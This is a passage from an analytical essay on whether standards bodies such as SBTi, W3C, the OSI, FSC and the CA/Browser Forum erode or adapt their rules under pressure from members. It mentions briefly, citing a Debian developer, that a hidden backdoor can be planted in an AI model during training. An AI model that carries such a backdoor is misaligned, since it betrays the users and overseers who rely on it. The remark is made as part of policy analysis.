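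Within days, staff wrote to management asking the board to withdraw its statement and calling on the chief executive to resign. They complained that the board had bypassed the organisation's own process for changing a standard. The written process required research, a draft, a public consultation and approval by a separate technical council of independent experts before the board could adopt the text. On 12 April, SBTi added a clarification to the statement, saying that its standards had not changed and that any change would have to follow the procedure.

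Through its procedure, SBTi then reached a different answer. In July 2024 it published a review of the evidence it had collected, which suggested that many types of carbon credit did not deliver the promised emissions reductions. In 2025 SBTi consulted on two drafts of its revised corporate standard. Neither draft let companies count ordinary carbon credits towards their supply-chain targets, but both offered separate recognition for buying credits in addition to cutting their own emissions.

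The staff had no vote, and their protest might have achieved little without a rule to point to. Under the written procedure, the board's announcement could not take effect by itself, and the board had to produce evidence before the change rather than justify it afterwards. Whether evidence comes first is close to the test for telling erosion from adaptation. If the review had found that credits worked, SBTi could have accepted them under the same procedure.

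### Who held the vote

Only member banks could vote on the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's criteria. Under the same voting rule, they tightened the criteria in 2024 and relaxed them in 2025. When firms hold all the votes, the criteria follow the firms' circumstances and do not necessarily weaken. But when the banks' circumstances changed, nobody else could block the relaxation. At the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the firms subject to the standard had no vote, and a change needed the approval of both the board and the technical council, so each body was a veto player in Tsebelis's sense.

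An outside technical council with veto power could probably have preserved the text of the banks' 1.5°C requirement. But Texas objected to membership itself, and a bank can leave an alliance whatever its voting rules are. The alliance might therefore have closed in the same year with its strict criteria intact.

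## Case histories of open technical standards: web video and open-source AI

Only the banks themselves could vote on the climate targets they relaxed. The standards bodies for the web and open-source software involve a wider mix of people, including volunteers, campaigners and, in the web's case, its inventor. Critics have accused two of these bodies, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), of compromising a founding principle to stay relevant.

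### Copy-protected video in the browser

Film studios usually want streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), software that stops viewers from copying a film. Browsers used to use plug-ins for this. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a standard interface that replaces them. A page with an encrypted video uses EME to send requests through the browser to a separate program, called a content decryption module, which decrypts the video. W3C (2017) standardises the interface but not the module, and the only decryption system it requires browsers to support is a basic one called Clear Key. In practice, commercial films need proprietary modules, and the modules' owners decide which browsers may use them.

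This was new for W3C, whose standards had let anyone build a browser without asking permission. W3C members promise not to enforce their patents against people who implement its standards. But section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, like similar laws elsewhere, forbids breaking DRM even for a lawful purpose. A security researcher who bypasses a DRM module to look for flaws could be sued, and so could a company that adds an unauthorised feature to a video player. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that belonged to W3C, gave the example of changing a video's colours for colour-blind viewers. EFF wrote to other members that W3C had never before designed a protocol to give companies the power to bring such lawsuits.

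### Whether browsers would have built it anyway

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and was then W3C's Director, ruled in 2013 that protected video was within W3C's remit, over a formal objection from EFF. Techdirt's *Disappointing* (2013) reported his argument that if W3C excluded it, people would go back to Flash, a proprietary plug-in.

Berners-Lee set out the full argument four years later in W3C's *On EME in HTML5*. He wrote that W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything", so if it refused, browser makers would develop the interface elsewhere. If browsers had no such interface, studios could move their films to phone apps or set-top boxes. Apps can collect far more information about viewers than a module that the browser confines to a "sandbox" with limited access to the rest of the computer.

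The threat here was that companies would proceed without W3C's approval, not that they would give up their membership. It was credible by 2017 because most browsers already supported EME. But they had adopted it while W3C was developing it, so their support doesn't show what would have happened if W3C had refused in 2013. In Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards*, free software campaigners objected to the claim that W3C was powerless. One of them, Zak Rogoff, conceded that a refusal could not have stopped DRM but thought it would have weakened DRM's public standing.

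### The promise not to sue

EFF eventually offered to drop its opposition in return for a covenant modelled on W3C's patent policy. Companies in the working group would promise not to use laws against breaking DRM unless they also had some other legal claim, such as copyright infringement. A studio could therefore not sue a researcher merely for bypassing the module. EFF surveyed American cases under these laws and found that the covenant would have allowed every case in the survey.

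According to W3C, its technical board had said that W3C policy should ensure outsiders could keep testing the web's security. Berners-Lee was sympathetic too, but the members never reached consensus on a covenant. He suggested in his 2017 post that this was because EME gave W3C little leverage and because the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue. The second reason is a serious objection to EFF's plan, because a covenant binds only those who sign it.

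On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee approved EME without the covenant. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* lists seven objections and his answers:

| Objection | Director's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Too little protection for users | Editors gathered the security rules in one place and clarified them |
| Hard for free software projects to support | Addressed, because free software can implement the interface itself |
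| No definition of the decryption module | Left for a possible later version |
| No covenant | Overruled, because only a minority of members wanted to make it a condition |
| Obstacles for people with disabilities | EME is better than the alternatives, and editors clarified the text |
| Obstacles for new companies | Addressed, because recent browsers had managed to support EME |
| Obstacles to archiving films | Outside W3C's scope |

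EFF replied that several of the promised benefits depended on the covenant. Outsiders can trust a sandbox only if researchers are free to test it. EME allows warnings about flashing lights that could trigger epileptic seizures, but Netflix's catalogue is too large for people to review by hand. EFF pointed out in its appeal that software could write the warnings automatically, but would have to bypass the DRM to do so.

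### The members' vote

Under W3C's rules, if 5% of members asked for a vote on a decision by the Director, a majority could overturn it, according to Boing Boing's *EFF has appealed the W3C's decision to make DRM for the web* (2017). EFF gathered enough support for what it called the first such appeal in W3C's history. It wanted members to vote on whether W3C should negotiate a covenant before publishing EME, but the notice from Mercier (2017), on W3C's staff, gave them only three options: approve the decision, reject it or abstain. Members who wanted both EME and the covenant could show this only by voting to reject the decision and hoping for new talks.

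In September, 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Supporters made up 58.4% of the 185 participants. W3C had more than 400 members, so fewer than half took part. Excluding abstentions, support was 65.5%, two votes short of the two-thirds majority that the banks' climate alliance required to change its criteria. The default also favored EME, which would go ahead unless a majority rejected it. Members might have voted differently under other rules, but the threshold and default clearly mattered more here than in the banks' lopsided vote.

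W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day, accusing W3C's leaders of abandoning consensus. As in the fair trade coffee and Triodos Bank cases, the member that left had wanted stricter terms.

W3C's best defence is that EME protected users better than plug-ins had, and that W3C had not dropped a covenant because it had never required one. Its chief executive added in W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate* that critics had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility. The critics' best answer is that W3C had protected people's freedom to implement and test every earlier standard, and protected it less for this one because of what companies would otherwise do. Nobody had found that the law posed less danger to researchers. Compared with W3C's earlier standards, this was erosion, even if most viewers were better off than they had been with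 plug-ins.

It is harder to judge whether W3C could have got more. Companies that could easily have managed without W3C still spent years seeking its approval, which suggests they valued it. EFF noted that W3C was contributing its patent pool, staff and moral authority. W3C probably had the most leverage in 2013, before browsers had adopted EME, but it started the work without mentioning a covenant. The Director later cited that omission as a reason not to let a minority hold up the result.

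### What counts as the source of an AI model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the Open Source Definition, which most of the software industry uses to decide what counts as open source. It requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. AI models are harder to classify because their behaviour depends on parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data. Developers can publish the parameters without the data, which may not give others what they need to study and change the model.

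In October 2024, after a two-year process, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. To meet it, developers must release the model's parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also share any training data they legally can, and say where to get data that is public or for sale. When they can't share data, such as medical records, they must describe it in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients.

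The main reason for this rule was legal. The Pile, an open dataset used to train the Pythia models, went offline after a copyright complaint, although sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks whether a model trained on such data would be open source only in Japan, and whether a model would lose its status if someone later retracted the legally available dataset it was trained on. The OSI also worried that a requirement to publish data would expose open developers to lawsuits that secretive companies could avoid. In addition, some privacy-preserving methods never create a shared dataset.

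Volunteers did much of the drafting. In one phase, working groups analysed existing AI systems and ranked the parts that people need in order to study and modify them, placing training data below training code and information about the data. In a later phase, volunteers tested the draft on real models. The process was open to public comment, and Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) reported that the data rule was the most "hotly debated" part. But the OSI's board had final authority.

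Critics argue that the new definition departs from the older one, because training data is as essential to a model as source code is to a program. According to FOSS Force (2025), critics including Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, said that systems meeting the new definition might not be open source. The OSI replies that people who modify a finished model often work from its parameters and code, and that the older definition never required users to be able to reproduce a program exactly.

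Mo Zhou, a developer of Debian, a free operating system made by volunteers, raised a practical problem with this reply in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025). Someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model during training. Zhou planned to build a small example and ask how anyone would remove the backdoor by editing the model's weights. The OSI's rules would let an owner retrain the model on clean data instead, but few volunteers could afford to retrain a large model.

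### A standard that nobody meets

The OSI also argued that a stricter rule would achieve very little. If every developer had to release all training data, open-source AI would be limited to models trained on fully open data, a niche the OSI predicted "would be tiny". It wanted real examples from the start to show policymakers what open-source AI looked like. According to this argument, a standard that nobody meets has no effect, because there are no examples for developers to imitate or governments to favour.

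The OSI did not relax the rule far enough to admit the best-known models. In its tests, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), Open Future valued the definition mainly for clearly stating what is not open source, though it considered the data question unsettled. The OSI was probably not trying mainly to please large technology companies, since it excluded most of their models.

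The claim that almost nothing would pass a stricter rule is plausible but partly depends on the law. The developers of Pythia and OLMo had published their training data, so at least these two might have passed a full-data rule until a court or a copyright complaint made that data unavailable. The OSI could also have offered two levels, the higher one for models whose data anyone can download. It has said that other organisations are free to add such requirements.

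Debian's *General Resolution* (April 2025) proposed keeping models out of the main section of Debian's archive if they came without their original training data or training program. Zhou wanted this strict rule while accepting that almost no useful model would pass, which an appendix published by Debian also acknowledged. It added that early free software developers could write a program such as Emacs by themselves, while volunteers today cannot easily train a large model. But users could still download models from elsewhere, so Debian would lose little by leaving them out.

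The two organisations want different things from a standard. A label meant to encourage better practice needs some firms to qualify, whereas a rule that decides what Debian distributes has an effect even if no model passes, because it keeps unsuitable models out. The rule also preserves the meaning of "free software" until someone can meet it.

The OSI left its software definition unchanged, so its new definition can be judged against it. Legal difficulties make full data release hard, but they don't reduce users' need for the data, just as faster warming did not make the 1.5°C limit less necessary. The volunteers' ranking is better evidence because it addresses what people need to modify a model. If the volunteers were right, not requiring full data release is an adaptation for that purpose. The ranking is weaker evidence about what people need to find backdoors or hidden biases. That may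 require the data itself, so for that purpose the rule looks more like erosion.

### The disputed board election

Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a former OSI director, ran for the OSI's board in 2025 on a joint platform that included repealing the AI definition. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* reported that they also objected to a clause in the board's agreement requiring directors to "support publicly all Board decisions". Carlo Piana, a sitting director and fellow candidate, defended the principle in *A Vision for OSI's Future*, arguing that public contradictions weaken an organisation's credibility.

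The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had told candidates that only the winners would need to sign the board agreement. After the vote, it told all of them to sign by a deadline just to be considered, according to Kuhn's *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?*. The OSI said in *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) that it had excluded three candidates from the tally, two for not signing the current agreement and one for returning it late. A petition covered by FOSS Force (2025) identified them as Kuhn, Fontana and Bentley Hensel, and asked for the full count.

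The OSI had also made earlier mistakes, announcing the wrong division of seats between its two groups of voters and rejecting the candidacy of Luke Faraone, another opponent of the AI definition. In *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025), Kuhn blamed repeated errors and wrote that he did not think the election was "rigged". Because the OSI never published a count that included the excluded candidates, outsiders cannot tell how much support repeal had. The results were also only advisory, and the board made the appointments itself, so even a clear win would not have guaranteed the reformers seats.

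The OSI's executive director left that October. The following year, the OSI cancelled its spring election. It acknowledged in its *2026 OSI Elections Update* that confusion about the advisory vote had damaged trust, and it asked a working group to recommend a better process by September 2026. When Duane O'Brien took over as executive director in April, FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) described a community still concerned about the definition and the election. In November the OSI announced, in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings about the definition's future.

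### Fees, founders and open drafting

W3C's members pay fees that cover much of the cost of its staff, and only they, not the billions of people who use browsers, could vote in the appeal. *Leading the W3C To Its Full Potential*, an essay by an employee of one member, The New York Times, asks whether this amounts to "pay-to-play". It also lists many limits on members' power, such as public drafting, a duty to answer substantial comments from anyone, and a Director over whom members had little control. Some critics suspected that W3C feared losing corporate money. Berners-Lee said he worried that the industry would bypass W3C, which would have been a concern even without fees.

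As the W3C's independent Director, Berners-Lee could probably have refused EME even if most of the paying members wanted it, but he approved it. A founder with final authority can protect a principle from members, but only if the founder interprets it strictly. Perens had no such authority over the OSI's definition and could only criticise it from outside.

Open drafting improved the details of both standards. It also put each side's reasons on record, which makes the test for erosion much easier to apply here than to the 2005 organic rider. Critics still had no veto. They could get the editors to clarify EME's security rules but not to add the covenant.

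Debian decides much more directly, because its roughly 1,000 developers can vote on a proposal themselves. Even so, Zhou withdrew the 2025 proposal before a vote, because people had had too little time to prepare alternatives and nobody knew how many packages it would affect. Sam Hartman withdrew a competing option and apologised to Zhou that the community was not ready (Hartman, 2025, *Withdrawing my option*). A stricter proposal would have accepted only models trained on legally obtained works, and its author submitted it again in a February 2026 mailing-list message.

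In August 2026 Debian's developers voted on a related question, whether contributors may use AI to write code and other material. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that a complete ban needed three votes in favour for every one against, because it would have changed the project's founding Social Contract. It got 144 votes to 257. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and makes contributors responsible for what they submit. It beat a milder ban, which covered only AI output, by 251 votes to 139. The vote shows that volunteers can choose permissive rules even when no company has a vote, though it did not settle whether a model without its training data counts as free software.

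## Forest certification: counted rules and recorded votes

The two main forest labels in the United States, the activist-backed Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the industry-backed Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), added requirements over the years, whereas in a simple race to the bottom they would have dropped requirements to attract or keep members. According to Judge-Lord and colleagues, competing labels together regulate about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland, including most of the land that corporations own.

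### Counting the rules

Judge-Lord and colleagues took a list of 48 social and environmental issues, from the size of clearcuts to workers' right to organise, from a US Green Building Council report. For the years between 2008 and 2016, they counted how many of these issues each label addressed (its scope) and how many carried mandatory requirements (its prescriptiveness).

The range of topics that the two labels covered barely changed. Both began to cover carbon emissions in 2010, and SFI's text often resembled FSC's, so they would have looked much alike to a buyer who compared only topics. Both labels became more prescriptive, but FSC did so to a greater degree, a pattern that Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". FSC's American standard had many more requirements than the national template it built on, while SFI made a series of smaller revisions.

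The two labels also added different sorts of rules. FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost firms money, and many of SFI's may even have benefited them, as Judge-Lord and colleagues report. Their comparison of the two texts shows how labels with a similar scope can ask for very different things:

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning forest into other land | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
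| Old-growth forest | Conserve it, and restore some where it would naturally occur | Support programmes that conserve it |
| Public reporting | Required on public and private land | Required on public land |
| Workers' right to organise | Let workers organise, and set up a way to resolve disputes | Obey the law and give training on workers' rights |

Judge-Lord and colleagues suggest two reasons why an industry label would tighten its rules. Companies want a label that outsiders find credible, so SFI has to cover roughly what FSC covers. An industry can also use its label to make every member contribute to a shared benefit, such as a better collective reputation.

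The result partly fits Fischer and Lyon's model, in which an industry association sets a laxer standard than a non-governmental organisation. In one of their simulations, the organisation loosened its own standard in response, but FSC did not. The labels also did not move closer together. According to *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2015), an earlier theory had predicted that each label would try to win over the other's supporters, so the two would become more similar without becoming identical.

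In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, Overdevest (2010) likewise presents the forest sector as a case of "ratcheting standards". But campaigners watched forest labels unusually closely, so labels in other industries may not follow the same pattern. In *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) list the pressures that forest labels rely on, including price premiums, market access and boycott campaigns, and argue that government policy can strengthen them.

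It is less clear that competition caused the tightening. When both labels added carbon rules in 2010, one may have been copying the other, or both may have been reacting to climate politics. Counting mandatory rules also doesn't measure how demanding each rule is. Judge-Lord and colleagues could compare most limits only in words and could not add them up. They also did not examine auditing, which varies widely among the certifiers that compete to audit FSC forests.

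When FSC, the stricter label, adds an expensive rule that SFI doesn't have, forest owners have another reason to switch to SFI. FSC's members have to weigh this whenever they vote on the rules. FSC has published enough of the results to show how companies and campaigners voted.

### How FSC members vote

FSC's highest authority is its General Assembly, which normally meets every three years. According to FSC US, the economic, social and environmental chambers each hold a third of the votes. Each chamber's votes are split equally between the global North and the global South, regardless of how many members each has. Within each half, organisations share 90% of the votes and individuals share 10%.

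A motion needs two thirds of the votes overall and more than half of the votes in every chamber, according to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025). Abstentions do not count for or against, but members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part.

Because the chambers have equal weight, the overall result is the average of the three chambers' results. Suppose that 90% of the environmental chamber, 90% of the social chamber and 40% of the economic chamber support a motion. The average is 73%, which is above two thirds, but the motion fails because most of the economic chamber opposed it.

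The chamber rule therefore lets a small bloc stop a motion. Under FSC's rules, opponents need just over half of one chamber, or about a sixth of all votes, whereas a two-thirds rule alone would require more than a third of all votes. Northern companies hold 45% of the economic chamber's vote, so if they agree with each other, they need only a few allies to block any motion.

The best public record of this rule in use is FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017), which gives the result in each chamber for many of the votes. Members voted on 35 motions that year and passed 15. Four of the rejected motions had more than two thirds of the overall vote, and all four failed in the economic chamber:

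| 2017 motion | Economic | Environmental | Social | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise Indigenous cultural landscapes | 47% | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| Make digital maps of certified forests available | 42% | 96% | 84% | 74% |
| Write guidelines on humane animal management | 35% | 91% | 81% | 69% |
| Develop a strategy and tools for forest restoration | 34% | 73% | 96% | 67% |

The companies did not always get their way. A motion to change how FSC runs public consultations also failed, with support from 69% of the economic chamber but only about 40% of each of the others. A defeat was not always final. Members rejected the motion on Indigenous cultural landscapes, but at the same assembly they approved another motion on the subject by a show of cards.

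These votes leave out some of what members wanted, because members withdrew 31 of the 71 motions they submitted in 2017, 22 of them during the assembly itself. Sponsors probably withdrew some as part of compromises and others because they could see that a chamber would reject them.

### Traceability in Bali

The next in-person assembly, in Bali in October 2022, considered a long-standing weakness in the label. A company that trades or processes FSC wood needs a "chain of custody" certificate, and auditors check each company's records separately. FSC had no system for matching the volume one company reported selling with the volume its customer reported buying. A dishonest trader could buy ten truckloads of certified timber, sell twenty as certified, and show the auditor records that appeared to be in order.

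Preferred by Nature's *FSC members call for improvement of Chain of Custody* reported that FSC had blocked 88 companies for fraud in the previous year, out of about 50,000 certificates. Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, said he suspected the number of false claims was significantly higher. Other labels had already solved the problem with online systems that compare sales and purchases.

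Motion 30 was a proposal for FSC to introduce volume tracking across its whole system. Its backers included Kingfisher, a British chain of home improvement shops, so the dispute was not purely between companies and campaigners. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, the motion won 74% of the overall vote and 90% of the environmental chamber, but the economic chamber voted against it by 54% to 46%. A swing of just over four percentage points in that chamber, or less than 1.5% of the total vote, would have passed it.

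Motion 54 concerned "empty" certificates, which companies advertise even though they may handle no certified wood. It won 69% of the vote overall and 93% in the environmental chamber, but 74% of the economic chamber voted against it.

Earthsight is a campaign group that has criticised FSC for years, so its figures need checking. FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that both motions failed, but only members can see the details. It also gives Motion 54 a title about "motivating" companies to increase their share of certified products, which is milder than the requirement to handle some certified wood that Earthsight describes.

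The percentages are consistent with FSC's voting rules. The averages imply that about 86% of the social chamber supported Motion 30 and about 88% supported Motion 54, and both figures are plausible. Rosoman (2022), who represented Greenpeace's New Zealand branch at the assembly, also reported in *Drive for restoration and remedy behind NGO cautious support for FSC changes* that the economic chamber had voted against Motion 30.

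Wood Central's *FSC Passes Motion 30* (2025) quotes a different account from Ewan Brown, who represented Kingfisher at the 2025 assembly. He said that in 2022 the economic chamber "missed quorum by just a few votes". Taken literally, this would mean that too few companies voted, but he may have meant that the motion narrowly missed a majority, which would match the other two accounts.

Earthsight's interpretation is less reliable than its numbers. Earthsight lists Motion 5, on FSC's internal performance and transparency, as another measure that the economic chamber vetoed. But the motion won only 52% of the overall vote, so it would have failed under the two-thirds rule even without the chamber's veto.

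### Moving the 1994 cut-off date

The same assembly relaxed one of FSC's oldest rules. Since the 1990s, FSC had refused to certify plantations on land that a company had cleared of natural forest after November 1994. Motion 37 moved the date to the end of 2020. According to Preferred by Nature's *Resounding “yes” to motion 37* (2022), the motion passed in every chamber, with more support in the environmental chamber (90%) and the social chamber (86%) than in the economic chamber (71%).

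Their main reason was to get companies to remedy past damage. Under the old rule, a company that had cleared forest in 2000 could never certify that land, whatever it did to make up for the damage. The new rule lets it apply if it restores as much forest as it converted between 1994 and 2020, as FSC Australia & New Zealand's *FSC members vote to enable implementation of the Policy to Address Conversion* explains. The company must also remedy the harm to local people, and land cleared after 2020 stays ineligible. Rosoman estimated that two Indonesian paper companies, Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) and APRIL, would together have to restore more than a million hectares.

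Supporters also thought the old date was unfair. New Zealand, the United States, Brazil and many European countries had already replaced large areas of natural forest with plantations by 1994, so their companies could certify those plantations. Indonesia developed most of its plantations later. Soeprihanto (2022) reported in *Fairness and equality for all in forest management certification* that plantations made up only 3.2% of the FSC-certified area in Indonesia. Soeprihanto spoke for the country's forest concession holders, who would gain from the change, but Rosoman made the same argument for Greenpeace.

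There was also a commercial reason for the new date. FSC's growth had stagnated, and Soeprihanto pointed out that the change could help it grow from 200 million certified hectares to its target of 300 million. Preferred by Nature welcomed the prospect of new members, including rubber plantations that supply tyre makers. It audits forests for FSC, so it had an interest in more of them being eligible.

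The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the motion, which it considered a serious risk to FSC's reputation. It argued in *The FSC changes its rules* that many communities with complaints against FSC members were still waiting for a remedy, so there was little reason to trust FSC with a much larger task. Rosoman supported the motion but worried that companies might use the process to improve their image before they had restored anything. APP and APRIL both said they intended to take part, according to Mongabay's *With FSC rule change, deforesters once blocked from certification get a new shot* (2022).

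Whether this was erosion depends on which harm the rule was meant to prevent. The rule became a weaker deterrent to clearing forest. Nobody had found that clearing forest after 1994 was harmless, and a company that clears forest today might reasonably hope that FSC will move the date again. But the new rule offers a remedy for people and forests already harmed, which the old one did not. It also gave nobody an incentive to clear more land before the deadline, which had passed almost two years before the vote.

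The remedy has been slow and contentious. FSC suspended APP's remedy process and later resumed it, according to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy*. In the month the process resumed, APRIL hired Carstensen, who had led FSC when its members approved the new date. FSC rejected suggestions of a conflict of interest.

### The 2025 assembly

FSC members voted on 36 motions in Panama in October 2025 and passed 16 (FSC, 2025). One of the 16 revived the traceability proposal, with Kingfisher again as proposer and the World Wildlife Fund as seconder. The 2022 motion had called for FSC to implement a tracking system, but the more cautious 2025 version called for a "roadmap" towards one, beginning with a detailed feasibility study. By then, Earthsight was warning that 20% to 30% of certification claims could be fraudulent. Lesprom's *FSC defends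 integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reported that FSC defended its integrity and pointed to its new tracing platform. The economic chamber's veto had delayed the reform by three years and probably weakened it.

Members also agreed to replace the 2014 rule that certified companies must preserve 80% of their intact forest landscapes. Companies in the Congo Basin said the rule could put more than half of a concession off limits, and some gave up their certificates. In 2022 members voted to allow lower thresholds in some places, with extra safeguards, according to Soil Association's *Highlights from the FSC General Assembly 2022* (2022). Motion 45 in 2025 went further, replacing the fixed threshold with targets for each landscape and regular monitoring of wildlife and other indicators. It passed by an overwhelming majority, according to ATIBT's *FSC GA*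 (2025). ATIBT, which represents the tropical timber trade, supported the motion, as did the World Wildlife Fund.

The biologist Joeri Zwerts, an individual member of the environmental chamber, wrote the motion. Zwerts's published research had shown that FSC certification benefited large mammals such as gorillas and elephants in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. Zwerts argues in Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* that governments have already designated these areas for logging, so if certified companies stay out, uncertified or illegal loggers will move in. Zwerts also said that without the motion, FSC "would quickly lose all relevance in the Amazon".

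This change looks more like adaptation than most of the loosening described so far, because members had commissioned regional studies of the 80% rule in 2017 and had wildlife research to consult. But the wildlife research is evidence that certification improves logging, not that intact forest is equally safe when less of it is set aside. The fear of losing the Amazon is plainly an exit threat. The new rule protects forests only if FSC can detect damage through monitoring and make companies respond.

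Comparing the approved motions with the full list in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) shows that several proposals for stricter oversight failed, including motions to strengthen the integrity of certification, increase oversight of auditors and protect the integrity of the remedy process. The Jakarta Post's *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025) had opposed the motion on remedy, praising the existing framework as a "win-win solution". FSC has not published the chamber results for these votes, so it is impossible to tell whether the companies blocked the motions or support was lacking more widely.

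### What the chamber veto changed

Because the chambers have equal weight, companies cannot pass anything alone. The requirement for a majority in every chamber gives each one a veto, which matters when the other two outvote it. In the published figures for 2017, and in the Bali votes on traceability and empty certificates, the outvoted chamber was always the economic one. The veto therefore protected companies from new obligations more often than it protected forests from weaker rules.

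The veto could also protect a rule. If 90% of both the economic and social chambers wanted to drop a rule and only 30% of the environmental chamber agreed, the motion would have 70% support overall, and only the veto would stop it. No such case appears in these results, but companies may not bother to propose a change that they know environmental groups will reject. In Bali, the social and environmental chambers defeated a motion to change the grounds for expelling members. Earthsight says that the motion would have let FSC expel its critics, and that 73% of the economic chamber supported it. Members also rejected proposals to delete one of FSC's criteria and to review where its rules on consent from local communities apply, but the results by chamber for those votes are not public.

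If timber firms had no veto, those that the other chambers repeatedly outvoted might have left for a rival label. Kingfisher eventually got a traceability motion passed by persuading companies rather than outvoting them, which may make the companies more willing to comply. However, the delay left the old system in place for three more years.

The veto also makes it hard to change who holds power. In 2017, a proposal to add a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples won 60% of the vote in the social chamber, but only 14% in the environmental chamber and 7% in the economic chamber. Members rejected it again in 2025. A new chamber would presumably have diluted the power of the existing chambers and added another veto, so the chambers that had to approve it had a reason to vote against it.

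Winning a vote also does not guarantee action. In 2017, 83% of members, including 65% of the economic chamber, supported a motion on the integrity of certification. Much of the discussion behind it was about forest companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Earthsight says that FSC commissioned a report, which acknowledged the threat and recommended more research. FSC then cited higher costs and the risk that few companies would adopt a new system, and did not change how auditors are paid.

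Environmental groups consented to all the major relaxations. In the banks' climate alliance, by contrast, only the regulated firms could vote. The significance of that consent depends on which groups remain in the environmental chamber. Greenpeace International left FSC in 2018, and Earthsight reports that many of the founding environmental groups have also left. When strict members leave, the chamber keeps its veto, but the remaining members may be more willing to compromise.

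## Web security certificates: votes and the power of browsers

The companies that issue security certificates for websites can vote down new rules, but they can't leave for a rival scheme as timber companies can leave the Forest Stewardship Council. This is because Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which certificates the main web browsers accept, and a public website has little use for a certificate that its visitors' browsers reject. The limits on how long certificates last have become steadily stricter, at one point even though most issuers had voted against the change.

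### What a website certificate does

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. To do this, it uses a certificate, a file that links the site's domain name to a public key. The browser uses the key to check the site's identity and set up an encrypted connection. A certificate authority, or issuer, confirms that the applicant controls the domain and then signs the file. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers called a root store. If a site's issuer is not on the list, the browser shows a warning, and many visitors turn back. Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google each keep a root store and set their own conditions for joining it, as *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains.

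Issuers are in much the same position as forest auditors, because the website owner chooses and pays them. Owners have little reason to pay extra for a careful issuer, because certificates of the same type work identically and visitors rarely notice who issued them. Any issuer can also sign a certificate for any domain, so a bank that buys from a careful issuer is still exposed if an impostor gets a certificate from a careless one. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a small Dutch issuer that had passed its audits, created 531 false certificates for domains that included Google's and Facebook's.

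The cheapest certificates require only "domain validation", in which the applicant shows control of the domain, for example by answering an email. An issuer can complete this check in minutes. More expensive types also require checks on the organisation behind the site. In the early 2000s, GeoTrust and GoDaddy began to sell domain-validated (DV) certificates at low prices, and in 2005 a larger issuer, Comodo, called a meeting in New York to discuss the threat. An interviewee quoted in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, 2023) said the aim was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs". The established issuers warned of a race to the bottom on security, though they were also protecting their profit margins.

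The plan failed, but the meeting grew into the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules. In 2007 the Forum published rules for the most thorough type of certificate. After the DigiNotar break-in, it adopted Baseline Requirements for all publicly trusted certificates. The requirements took effect in July 2012.

The feared price war was slow to arrive. In *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues found that domain-validated certificates cost from nothing to $249 in the early 2010s, and that expensive brands had large market shares. They concluded that there was no race to the bottom. Large customers paid for help managing thousands of certificates, and for a well-known brand they could point to if something went wrong. But customers could not observe how secure an issuer was, so high prices gave issuers little reason to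 be careful. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, later automated domain validation and made it free. By January 2023 it accounted for 62% of the certificates in a large sample of websites that Srivastava and colleagues collected.

### Two groups of voters

The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* divide voting members into certificate issuers and "certificate consumers", who are mostly browser makers. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers. Abstentions do not count for or against, but more than half of the active members must take part. Each organisation has one vote, and a company that qualifies for both groups must choose one. In 2023 there were 55 issuers and 11 browser makers with voting rights. Website owners and the public can follow the debates but cannot vote.

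As with the chambers in forest certification, each group can block the other. Just over a third of the issuers who vote can stop a proposal, even if every browser maker supports it. However, the Forum cannot enforce its rules. Issuers follow them because browser makers require it as a condition of staying in their root stores, and browser makers can add their own conditions.

### Five votes on one question

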